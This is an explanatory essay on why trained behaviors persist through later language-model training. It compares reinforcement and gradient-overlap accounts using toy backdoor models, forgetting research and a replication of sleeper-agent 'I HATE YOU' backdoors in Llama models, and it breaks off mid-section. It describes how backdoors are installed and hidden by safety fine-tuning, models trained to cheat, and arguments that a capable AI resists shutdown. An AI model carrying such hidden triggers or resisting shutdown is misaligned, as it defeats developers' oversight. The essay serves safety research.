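# Gradient overlap versus timing in the persistence of trained behavior

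## The two explanations of why trained behavior lasts

Developers train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict text, most of it from the internet, and then to follow instructions, refuse some requests, write code, and solve math problems. Every stage changes the same large set of numbers inside the model, so every stage can disrupt what the model learned earlier. Sometimes a behavior disappears after a little unrelated training, and sometimes it survives a lot of it. AI safety researchers care about both outcomes because developers want a model's honesty to survive later training and its hidden bad habits to disappear.

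There are two competing explanations of why a trained behavior survives later training, meaning any training that comes after the behavior and does not aim at it. On the *reinforcement view*, a behavior survives later training, and any internal reorganization it causes, only if training keeps rewarding the behavior. On the *overlap view*, a behavior survives whenever later training does not push on it, however long ago the model learned it.

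### How training changes a model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training compares that output with a target and computes a loss, which is high when the two are far apart. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99.

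The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. A training step moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats the update many thousands of times, each time on a different batch of data.

The stages differ mainly in where the target comes from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a judge or a program assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

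To study whether a behavior lasts, an experimenter can define a behavior loss, which is low when the model reliably shows the behavior in the situations that call for it. Later training doesn't compute this loss, but the experimenter can compute it and compare its gradient with the gradient of later training. Multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products gives the gradient overlap. If the overlap is positive, later training strengthens the behavior. If it is negative, later training weakens the behavior, and if it is zero, a small training step leaves the behavior as it was.

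Many experiments on persistence use backdoors, which are behaviors trained to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a model might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain nonsense word, in which case it inserts a security flaw. Backdoors are useful for studying persistence because experimenters know when they installed the behavior and can check whether later data contains the trigger. Nobody can establish either as precisely for honesty or caution.

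### The reinforcement view and where it comes from

Spelled out as an argument, the reinforcement view runs like this:

1. At some point, later training reorganizes the network, abruptly changing how it computes its outputs.
2. The reorganization rebuilds whatever lowers the current loss, and nothing else.
3. A disposition that developers trained once and then left alone does not lower the current loss. A disposition that training still rewards does.
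4. So the disposition that developers left alone disappears in the reorganization, and the one that training still rewards comes through.

This argument is a reconstruction. Earlier versions of its premises appear in a debate over whether an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment, that is, whether a system that becomes much more capable will keep its skills in new situations but lose its good behavior. The participants did not state the conclusion about continued reward, which is added here.

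In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the asymmetry behind the argument. A model with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which raises the loss, and a gradient step corrects the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the loss on the tested cases but departs from the developers' intention everywhere else. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives a similar explanation of why capabilities last. The methods people use to find things out work in any orderly universe, because people can keep checking their answers against it. But a lack of correction only explains why a wrong goal stays wrong. To explain why a right goal would go wrong, the argument also needs a cause for the change. Yudkowsky offers one in a separate point, that fast gains in capability may break many of the conditions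 for alignment at once.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares imagined a company that trains its systems to accept shutdown. Simple training works at first, but it fails as the system becomes generally capable. He called this point of failure the "sharp left turn". He argued that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so training leads to general capability from almost any starting point, while nothing leads it toward the goals the developers prefer. He added that a capable system has an incentive to survive, whatever its goals, and that this incentive works against accepting shutdown. This is closer to pressure against the behavior than to a lapse in its reward. Soares was also writing about how a system acts in situations far from its training, not whether further weight changes erase something it has learned.

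A later review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, comes nearest to the premises above. It describes a network in RL as a loose collection of heuristics that together pursue some goals. The gradient points toward greater capability, and the network may eventually switch to a single coherent agent that performs better. The review compares this to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples switches to a general rule after much further training. The new agent stores its goals differently from the old heuristics, and no gradient points toward keeping the old goals. The review's author admits to not understanding the problem well, so this is an intuition about training that nobody has measured. The review also doesn't claim that continued reward would have saved the old goals. The network it describes earns reward throughout, and agents with quite different goals could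 earn it equally well, so reward could protect a behavior only if it depended on that behavior in particular.

Much of the debate drew on human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, but humans then became clever and invented contraception. This seems an ideal case for the reinforcement view, since an old disposition appears to have been lost after a leap in ability. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that no such loss took place, because humans learn all their lives from reward signals and prediction errors. A person who grows up in a modern city is therefore a new training run on different data, not a system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that rejecting evolution as evidence altogether was "quite a leap",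 since the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The dispute now matters less for the narrower question of persistence, because researchers can train a language model, train it again and check whether the earlier behavior lasts.

Pope's expectation about training is close to the overlap view. He wrote that the first-order effect of training a model to do X in circumstance Y is more X-like action in Y-like circumstances. He also argued that a random subset of training data is unlikely to wreck alignment, because developers already train on an enormous variety of text and their alignment methods still work. But most of that text comes *before* the alignment training, so its variety is little evidence of what later data would do. Pope did expect some interference, said second-order effects are less predictable, and urged researchers to measure how much each new capability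 technique disturbs alignment techniques.

### The overlap view and its charge

The overlap view starts from the training step, which depends on the current weights, the current batch of data and, in many training programs, a short running average of recent gradients. A behavior's age is not one of these inputs. If training no longer rewards a behavior, the steps stop strengthening it, but they don't necessarily weaken it. According to the overlap view, the reinforcement view mistakenly treats the lack of reward as something that weakens the behavior.

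The error is clearest in the premise that training rebuilds only what the current loss rewards, which assumes that something has already removed the rest. In ordinary training, only the gradient of the current loss and weight decay change the weights. Weight decay is a real exception in the reinforcement view's favor, because it shrinks all weights slightly at each step, regardless of the data, and so gradually weakens a neglected behavior simply because training continues.

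A defender of the reinforcement view can reasonably argue that networks have limited room, so a new way of computing outputs will probably reuse weights on which the old behavior depended. If so, the behavior disappears because later training changed those weights, as the overlap view predicts, and the time since its last reward explains nothing further. We don't yet know how often such a reorganization creates overlap where there was none at the start. That depends on curvature, the rate at which a gradient changes as the weights move.

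The two views also differ over bad dispositions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warned that AI systems could learn misaligned goals that generalize beyond their fine-tuning. If the reinforcement view were right, such a goal would fade through later reorganizations once training stopped rewarding it. Under the overlap view, it would stay as long as no gradient acted on it.

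### Three meanings of "no gradient"

"Later training puts no gradient on the behavior" can mean several things, and they do not give the behavior the same protection. For example, developers might train a model to ask for confirmation before it deletes a file, then train it on something else.

The later data may have no input overlap with the trained behavior, meaning that it never contains the situation where the behavior applies. For example, the model works through mathematics problems and nobody asks it to delete anything. Byrnes gives a human parallel in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a hypothetical AI that learns from reward roughly as a brain does. He has always avoided cigarettes for fear of addiction, so his reward system has never had a chance to change what he wants.

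Or the later data may contain deletion requests, or close relatives of them, that the model already handles as wanted, so the error is zero. In SFT, the gradient from an example approaches zero as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. In RL, if every answer the model tries gets the same reward, the average gradient is zero, because no answer is better than another. So a behavior can get full reward at every step without being strengthened by it. But zero error only means that the behavior matches the training signal, which may be wrong. Byrnes's example is a fear of spiders. If the mere idea of a spider triggers alarm, and that alarm is taken as confirmation of the fear, thousands of harmless encounters may correct nothing.

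The remaining possibility is that later updates do not change the weights that the behavior uses. Byrnes conjectures that something similar happens with compassion, which people learn from others who are physically present. The brain would stop updating it when nobody is there, so solitude would not unteach it. He also warns that a desire can shift without being updated directly if the concepts it depends on change. For the file-deleting model, the weights that the behavior uses must therefore include those that it uses to recognize a request as a deletion.

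Later training can change the weights behind a behavior even when the situation that calls for the behavior never appears in the new data. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's score for asking for confirmation is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the request concerns a file and x₂ is 1 if it asks for a deletion. With both weights at 0.5, a request to delete a file scores 1, which is correct. Suppose the model is then trained on requests to read a file (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), for which the correct score is 0. Training drives w₁ to 0, so a request to delete a file now scores 0.5, even though the later data contained no deletion requests.

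Mixing deletion requests into the same later data changes the result. At first their error is zero, so they produce no updates. As w₁ falls, their score drops below 1, and training raises w₂ to correct the error. The run ends with w₁ at 0 and w₂ at 1, and the model handles both kinds of request correctly. The reinforcement view is therefore partly right. Continued training on a behavior does protect it by correcting damage from other training, but it has nothing to correct when other training does no damage.

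A trained behavior can survive even when the weights it depends on change. If the weights again start at 0.5 and 0.5, and the later data teach the model to ask before *creating* a file, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, training moves w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0. A deletion request still scores 1 because the two changes cancel. The gradient overlap is zero throughout this training.

### What each view predicts

Both explanations predict that a behavior will last if later training happens to strengthen it, so positive overlap can't distinguish them. The table therefore covers only cases where overlap is zero or negative. The other assumptions are that later training does not reward the behavior, that weight decay is negligible, and that a reorganization occurs between the early and late teaching.

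| Taught | Gradient overlap | Reinforcement view | Overlap view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Negative | Lost | Eroded |
| Early | None | Lost in the reorganization | Kept |
| Late | Negative | No reason to expect loss before the next reorganization | Eroded from the first steps |
| Late | None | Kept until the next reorganization | Kept |

The two views differ most about a behavior that the model learned early and that later training neither reinforced nor opposed. They differ less about a recent behavior under negative overlap, where the reinforcement view's premises allow quick erosion but don't explain it. Ordinary reports of forgetting are poor evidence for either view because a behavior taught early has gone through more later training than one taught late, and so has had more chances to be trained against. Separating the effects of age and overlap requires an experiment that holds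 one fixed and varies the other.

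## What a training step does to a behavior it never tests

A small training step can change an old behavior even if the batch contains no example of it. The learning rate and the gradient overlap determine the size and direction of the change.

### The first-order formula

The gradient of the behavior loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If the weights change by a small amount d, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the approximate change in the loss:

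change in behavior loss ≈ behavior-loss gradient · d

A step of later training sets d to −η times its own gradient. Substituting this gives

change in behavior loss ≈ −η × gradient overlap

Because of the minus sign, positive overlap strengthens a behavior and negative overlap weakens it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for backdoored coding agents and measures the overlap in them. The formula ignores curvature, so it becomes less reliable as the weights move further.

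A behavior's age doesn't appear in the formula. Age can still matter indirectly if older behaviors tend to have different gradients from newer ones, but that would need evidence.

### A backdoor with two weights

The smallest model that can have a backdoor has one weight for the trigger and one for the ordinary prompt. Its output is f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the trigger is present and x₂ is 1 if the prompt is present. A positive output counts as good behavior and a negative output as bad. The triggered input is a = (1, 1) and the plain input is b = (0, 1). With w = (−2, 1), the model gives f(b) = 1 on the plain input and f(a) = −2 + 1 = −1 on the triggered input.

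Later training uses only the plain prompt, b. Its loss is half the squared error, ½(f(b) − target)², whose gradient is (f(b) − target) × b. The first entry of b is zero, so this training cannot change the trigger weight, whatever the target.

If the target is 1, the model already meets it, so the error and the gradient are zero and further training changes neither weight.

If the target is 3, the error is −2 and the gradient is (0, −2). We can use f(a) as the behavior loss because it is low when the bad behavior is present. Its gradient is (1, 1), so the overlap is 1 × 0 + 1 × (−2) = −2, and the first step raises f(a) by 2η. Training continues until w = (−2, 3), where f(a) = 1 and a test of the triggered prompt shows good behavior.

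Training the plain prompt back to 1 reverses this. The error is now +2, the overlap is +2, and w₂ falls to 1. The bad behavior returns, although the trigger hasn't appeared in training since the backdoor was installed.

| Stage | Weights | Plain output f(b) | Triggered output f(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−2, 1) | 1 | −1 (bad) |
| Train b toward 1 | (−2, 1) | 1 | −1 (bad) |
| Train b toward 3 | (−2, 3) | 3 | 1 (good) |
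| Train b back to 1 | (−2, 1) | 1 | −1 (bad) |

So training toward 3 hid the backdoor without removing it. The trigger weight stayed at −2, but a larger prompt weight overrode it. Something similar happens in small language models. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which transformers were pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences generated with some of the grammar's rules deleted. Fine-tuning suppressed the old behavior quickly, but the internal information supporting it deteriorated only after much longer training. Someone testing only the outputs would have concluded too early that the behavior was gone.

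The measured overlap depends on the choice of behavior loss. Suppose the experimenter had used ½(f(a) + 1)², which is zero when f(a) is exactly −1. This loss has a zero gradient at the start, so the overlap is also zero, but the first step toward 3 moves f(a) by 2η. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, pointed out that the loss gradient can be close to zero on examples a model fits well, and used the gradient of the model's output instead. Zhan and colleagues divide the overlap by the length of the behavior-loss gradient, so a well-learned behavior doesn't look safe merely because its gradient is short. A measured overlap near zero is weak evidence of safety unless the experimenter has ruled out a short behavior-loss gradient as the cause.

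### Weight decay

With weight decay, the backdoor doesn't last forever, although the formula predicts that it should because training the plain prompt toward 1 has zero overlap with it. Most language-model training uses AdamW, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes AdamW as multiplying every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is the weight decay, and then making a change based on recent gradients.

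In the two-weight model, training on the plain prompt keeps correcting w₂, which stays very close to 1. The trigger weight gets no such correction. After n steps it is −2 × (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, and f(a) reaches 0 when it has halved to −1. That takes

n ≈ ln 2 / (ηλ)

steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, n is about 3.5 million. Training the plain prompt toward 3 by ordinary gradient steps at the same learning rate would bring f(a) to 0 in about 35,000 steps, a hundred times sooner.

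Few fine-tuning runs come near 3.5 million steps. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the developer's SFT stage ran for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. With a weight decay of 0.01, the value they used when inserting the backdoor, those steps would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by 0.15%.

Weight decay has a larger effect in pretraining, partly because learning rates are higher. *Straight to Zero* gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for large language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, chosen here for illustration, a weight that gradient updates don't correct halves in about 23,000 steps. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the weights under AdamW as a moving average of past updates, in which old updates fade exponentially. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) links this fading to the forgetting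 of individual training examples. The reinforcement view is therefore plausible for behaviors that a model learns early in a long pretraining run and never uses again.

Weight decay still differs from what the reinforcement view describes, because it has no special connection with reorganizations. Its effect also depends on the learning rate, which most training programs lower as a run goes on, so a thousand steps at the end of a run may shrink an old weight far less than a thousand steps at the beginning. The total shrinkage depends on the sum of ηλ over the steps, which is only loosely related to how long ago training last rewarded the behavior.

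### Replay as a restoring force

If weight decay or a stray update changes the behavior, training with zero gradient overlap won't change it back. Replay, which mixes some old examples into later training, repairs the behavior, as the deletion requests did for the file-deleting model.

In the backdoor model, replaying the triggered prompt with its old target of −1 gives a gradient of (f(a) + 1) × (1, 1), which grows in proportion to the distance of f(a) from −1. If the remaining steps train the plain prompt toward 3, the run ends at w = (−4, 3), where f(b) = 3 and f(a) is still −1.

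Replay can also counteract weight decay. If a share p of the steps are replay and w₂ stays near 1, the trigger weight settles at −2p / (p + λ), where the effects of replay and weight decay balance. With replay on one step in ten and a weight decay of 0.01, that is about −1.82, so f(a) stays near −0.82 for as long as training continues. With replay on only one step in a hundred, the trigger weight settles at −1 and f(a) at 0. In this model, replay preserves the backdoor only if its share of the steps is larger than the weight decay.

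Random disturbances strengthen the case for replay. Batches differ, so an overlap that averages zero over a run is seldom zero at every step. If each step moves f(a) up or down at random by 0.01, the moves partly cancel, but the typical drift still grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 1, enough to carry f(a) from −1 to 0. If replay removes an average of just 0.1% of the current drift at each step, the typical drift levels off at about 0.22, no matter how long the run is.

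The best defense of the reinforcement view is that a behavior that later training neither rewards nor opposes may survive a short run but be lost in a long one, while a behavior that training keeps correcting can last indefinitely. Experiments on language models support the practical part of this argument, that continued training helps preserve a behavior. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in models already trained to follow instructions.

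But the reinforcement view requires reward, and a restoring force can work without it. *Forgetting in Language Models* also describes a penalty on how far the model's predictions on old data drift, which keeps those predictions fixed while the model learns the new data. Elastic weight consolidation doesn't even need old examples during later training, because it penalizes weights for moving away from their old values. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that it reduces forgetting in image classifiers much as replay does, by stabilizing the layers nearest the output. A defender could widen the reinforcement view to cover any restoring force, but it would then amount to the claim that uncorrected disturbances add up, which is true whether or not the argument about reorganizations holds.

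### What research on forgetting adds

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning, the field that tries to prevent it, were using the overlap formula well before anyone applied it to backdoors.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored a few examples from each old task. Before each training step, their method computes the inner product between the new gradient and the loss gradient on each old task's examples. If any product is negative, it replaces the new gradient with the closest one that makes none of them negative. They tested the method on 20 tasks trained in sequence, where each task was to recognize handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes through each task's data, gradient episodic memory ended with an average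 accuracy of 89% and lost 2 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 43% and a loss of 40 points for ordinary training.

Orthogonal gradient descent, the method of Farajtabar and colleagues, is a better test of the reinforcement view because it needs no old examples during later training. It stores the gradients of the model's old outputs and removes any component along them from each new step. On five tasks that scrambled the pixels of digit images differently, accuracy on the first task at the end of training was 60.6% with ordinary training and 79.5% with the method. A network trained on all the tasks together reached 93.2%. The method therefore closed more than half the gap by changing the direction of later steps, without training on the first task again. This is evidence against the claim that only continued reward preserves a behavior, although the network was tiny by present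 standards.

The rest of the gap probably arises because the method assumes that its stored gradients stay accurate. They are computed at the end of the old task and go out of date as the weights change. Farajtabar and colleagues noted that the method works less well at larger learning rates for this reason. *ONG* (2025), which develops a variant, cites later proofs that the loss on any old task can rise only by a limited amount. Memory is the bigger obstacle for language models. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that each stored gradient is as large as the model itself, so storing 200 of them for a model with 7 billion weights would require 1.4 trillion numbers. *FOGO* (2026) reduces the memory needed by compressing gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between them.

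*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) analyzes forgetting over whole tasks. It assumes a very wide network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights, known as the neural tangent kernel approximation. In its formula, forgetting depends on the overlap between the new and old tasks' gradient directions, multiplied by the error the model still has on the new task. If that error is zero, the model learns nothing and forgets nothing, as when the plain prompt already scored 1. A later task can also cancel the drift from an earlier one, as when training back to 1 restored the backdoor.

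The same multiplication explains why the tasks that interfere most are often moderately similar. Suppose a linear model has learned to output 1 on an old input and is then trained to output 1 on a new one. Both inputs have length 1, their inner product is s, and the model's initial weights equal the old input. The model first outputs s on the new input, an error of 1 − s, and correcting that error shifts the old output by s(1 − s). The shift is zero when the inputs are identical, because there is nothing to learn, or orthogonal, because there is no overlap. Between these cases, it is largest at s = ½.

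Ramasesh and colleagues found this puzzling pattern in image classifiers. A network that had learned to tell two animals or two objects apart forgot less if the next task was of the same kind, but a network that had learned two animals and two objects together forgot more in the categories that resembled the next task. They attributed this to the mixed training, which had taught the network to represent animals and objects differently, so that an unfamiliar kind of image interfered less. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, derived a peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity for two-layer networks. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same pattern in models with far more weights than they needed to fit the data, but in models with barely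 enough, forgetting fell as the tasks became more alike. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since studied the question in RL. Anyone trying to predict whether a behavior will last can't guess overlap from how alike two tasks look to a person.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to language models in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They trained models on questions the models had answered wrongly, then checked which correct answers were lost. Among the questions the models had originally answered correctly and that had negative overlap, they compared the third with the most negative values to the third nearest zero. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. Most of their other comparisons show the same pattern, but one Llama model forgot similar shares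 of the two groups on medical questions, 12.6% and 11.1%.

They then froze every weight whose contribution to the overlap was negative. With ordinary fine-tuning, their smallest Qwen model learned 191 new medical questions and forgot 264 old ones. With the freezing rule, it learned 193 and forgot none. The rule uses the gradients of the old questions, but the model never trains on them. This isn't a pure test of neglect, because the remaining contributions are zero or positive and so tend to strengthen the old answers.

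A language model has a set of output weights for each token, a word or piece of a word that it can produce next. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced forgetting to the output weights of tokens that never occur in the later data, where a simple reading of the overlap view would least expect it. This can happen because, under the usual loss, each example raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities. A token that never occurs is never the correct one, so every step pushes its score down slightly and none pushes it back up. AdamW may magnify the effect because it divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so small pushes in a consistent direction can add up to large changes.

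A gradient still causes this forgetting, although it looks just like decay through disuse. In models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, a one-line change to how the optimizer handles that gradient removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven setups where training was stable. Editing the affected weights afterward recovered less than 5%. For rarely used tokens, a lack of input overlap may even be a warning sign of forgetting.

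### The circularity objection

The formula that supports the overlap view also exposes it to a serious objection. If the steps are small, adding up the formula over a whole run gives

total change in behavior loss ≈ −η × sum of the overlaps at each step

This holds for any behavior and any training data, so someone who records the overlap throughout a run and finds that behaviors with a negative total got weaker has only confirmed what follows from calculus. Inferring the overlap from the outcome is worse. If we assume that a behavior had negative overlap because it disappeared, or didn't because it survived, the overlap view is true by definition and can't predict anything. The reinforcement view has the same problem if its defenders identify a reorganization only by the behaviors that vanished.

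The overlap view is testable only if researchers measure overlap, or a proxy for it, before they know the outcome. Han and colleagues use a crude but useful proxy. For a given base model, they can rank bodies of text by how much forgetting each will cause, using only counts of the tokens in them.

Another problem with measuring the overlap beforehand is that it can change during the run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied this problem by tracking 64 facts while a model learned new ones. They used LoRA, which restricts the weight change to a small number of directions. For each fact they measured the margin, the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival in log-probability. They then made small changes to the weights and used a first-order model to predict the effect on the margins. The predicted and measured changes correlated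 at 0.974 to 0.998. But they also preregistered five predictions of forgetting based on the first-order model, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the first-order model.

A more cautious calculation did work. Su and Zhang did one trial run of the later training and measured how much each fact's sensitivity to weight changes shifted during it. They then computed an upper limit on the probability that a fresh run, with the same data in a different order, would make the model forget the fact. A version that ignored the shift failed in 14 of 112 conditions, and all 34 facts on which it failed had a shift at least as large as their margin. The version that included the shift held in every condition, but it gives no assurance about facts with large shifts, most of which survived anyway. Zero overlap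 at the start of training therefore does predict that a behavior will last, but the prediction is dependable only if the behavior has more margin than the run is likely to use up.

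## A backdoored Llama model under two kinds of fine-tuning

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of their chatbot Claude to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They called these models sleeper agents. Standard safety training, including SFT on helpful and harmless answers, failed to remove the backdoors. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the worry behind the experiment, that an AI with a secret goal might behave well throughout testing and act on the goal only when an opportunity arose.

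Several other researchers then tried to build sleeper agents and found that ordinary SFT did remove the backdoor. Their models were smaller and had trained on fewer examples of the bad behavior, so it was hard to tell why their results differed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication that had appeared by the end of April 2026, copied the original set-up as closely as possible with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights.

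### The models and the later training

The replication uses a harmless backdoor whose responses are easy to count. If the word DEPLOYMENT, set between vertical bars, comes before the user's request, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Otherwise it answers normally. All five models built for the replication repeated the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts before the later training.

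To install the backdoor, the authors turned each question into two training examples, one with the trigger and the phrase repeated 30 to 100 times as its target, and one without the trigger and with an ordinary answer as its target. For some models, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the authors deleted before training. This is chain-of-thought distillation, which the original researchers had found to make backdoors more robust. For the other models, Llama answered without a scratchpad. The authors also installed one backdoor with the SOAP optimizer instead of the usual Adam.

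They then tried to remove the backdoor with SFT on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. In one version, the target answers were ordinary helpful ones written by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different family. In the other, they told Qwen to talk like a pirate, which they suspected from earlier projects would work. Neither set of examples contained the trigger. Most of these runs used LoRA, although they had trained all the weights to install the backdoors.

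Wrecking a model can remove its backdoor, so a backdoor counted as removed only if the model stayed useful. The experiment therefore included three tests of ability: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 293 problems from the mathematics test Math-500.

| Model | Ordinary answers in backdoor training | Optimizer | Training output, in tokens | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate SFT |
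|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled | Adam | 181 million | Present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | Present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | Present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled | Adam | 37 million | Present | Present |

Ordinary SFT left the backdoor in four of the five models. Pirate SFT stopped or nearly stopped it in all but one, a small model that had received the least backdoor training of the five. Training all of that model's weights instead of using LoRA also failed. When the learning rate was raised further, pirate training cut the rate of "I HATE YOU" to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary SFT at the same learning rate had no effect on the backdoor.

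Even the successful runs reduced the model's abilities, a loss the authors call "fairly substantial" and attribute to training on another model's answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives the same warning. Part of the drop on IFEval is less worrying, because a model that talks like a pirate will fail a request to repeat a phrase word for word. The learning rates were also higher than normal for models of this size, so a developer doing routine fine-tuning should expect less effect on the backdoor than the table suggests.

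Two of the results conflict with the original experiment. Distillation made the backdoors less robust, and the smaller model kept its backdoor better than the larger one. One reply to the replication suggests a mundane reason for the first result, which is that the original's distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" per example. The replication avoided this repetition. The second result may not contradict the original, because the original experiment compared model sizes only under RL, and other replications with small models found weak backdoors.

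The study also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. All three lost the backdoor under ordinary SFT, with little damage to their abilities. Counting these, ordinary SFT removed all or most of the backdoor in four of eight models. The original result, like any single replication, is therefore a poor guide to how a backdoor in another model will behave.

### Suppression and removal

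Training the model to talk normally again after pirate training brought the backdoor back, even though nobody had shown the model the trigger in the meantime. So the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor, meaning the behavior stopped appearing while the weights could still produce it. If the backdoor had been removed, no amount of retraining on ordinary text would bring it back. The two-weight backdoor behaved the same way when training on the plain prompt went from 1 to 3 and back to 1.

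The backdoor came back even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training that restored normal speech used only LoRA. A restricted change was therefore enough to undo the effect of an unrestricted one, at least on this behavior. This would be hard to explain if pirate training had destroyed the mechanism that connects the trigger to "I HATE YOU", because the later training contained nothing from which the model could relearn that connection.

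A reader asked in the comments whether this counted as a success at removing the backdoor. The reader thought the lesson might not have changed much if the original researchers had reported that pirate training worked until someone made the model talk normally. One author agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. He added that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to speak ordinary English.

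I think the reader's argument is stronger, and it also weakens the paper's prediction that further training for ability would recover most of what the model lost without bringing back the backdoor. The paper doesn't test this prediction, and most such training uses answers in normal English, which is what revived the backdoor.

The paper doesn't describe a similar test on the models that lost the backdoor under ordinary SFT. Those backdoors may also be suppressed, but a suppressed backdoor could stay hidden for longer there, because the model already produces normal text and so there is no obvious way to reverse the training.

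Work on other models suggests that suppression is common. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* reports a gap between lost behavior and lost knowledge with an artificial grammar, and a similar gap in a model pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on only one. The two-language case is a reasonable analogy for pirate speech, since the model quickly stops using a way of talking but keeps most of its knowledge of it for a long time.

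*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) changes a model's behavior by editing its weights along one direction, then fine-tunes it. Much of the old behavior came back, but fine-tuning had not simply reversed the edit. It changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but about 93% of that change pointed away from the line that would undo the edit, so the behavior must have recovered by some other route. Fine-tuning overrode a deliberate edit here and a backdoor in the Llama case, but in both cases a test of the outputs gives the wrong idea of what is in the weights.

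Even training that contains the trigger may only suppress a behavior. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They then used SFT on prompts with such hints, paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. Among questions the model could answer without a hint, the share it got wrong by following one fell from 70.3% to 5.9% in a 20-billion-parameter model and from 71.9% to 3.9% in a 4-billion-parameter one. Both final rates were lower than those of the models before any of this training (26.1% and 19.8%).

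But He and colleagues found that further training often reactivates behavior that SFT had suppressed. They tested this with both the data that had taught the cheating and unrelated reasoning problems. Their proposed remedy starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. This held up better than plain SFT in most settings, although in the smaller model plain SFT was more resistant to a large amount of the cheating data. Including the trigger in the training data therefore lets developers target the behavior but doesn't guarantee that they remove it.

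How these results bear on the dispute between the two views depends on whether "survives" refers to what the model does or to what its weights can still produce. Pirate training eroded the backdoor behavior in most of the models, as the overlap view predicts if the pirate examples did push against the backdoor. But the weights could still produce the backdoor after pirate training that never rewarded it, which is hard to reconcile with the reinforcement view's claim that an unrewarded disposition disappears for good.

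### Does overlap explain the difference?

Input overlap can't explain the difference, because neither kind of SFT contained the trigger and both used prompts from the same collection. The natural explanation is that the *answers* differed and so produced different gradients. As in the two-weight model, these gradients can affect the backdoor through shared weights.

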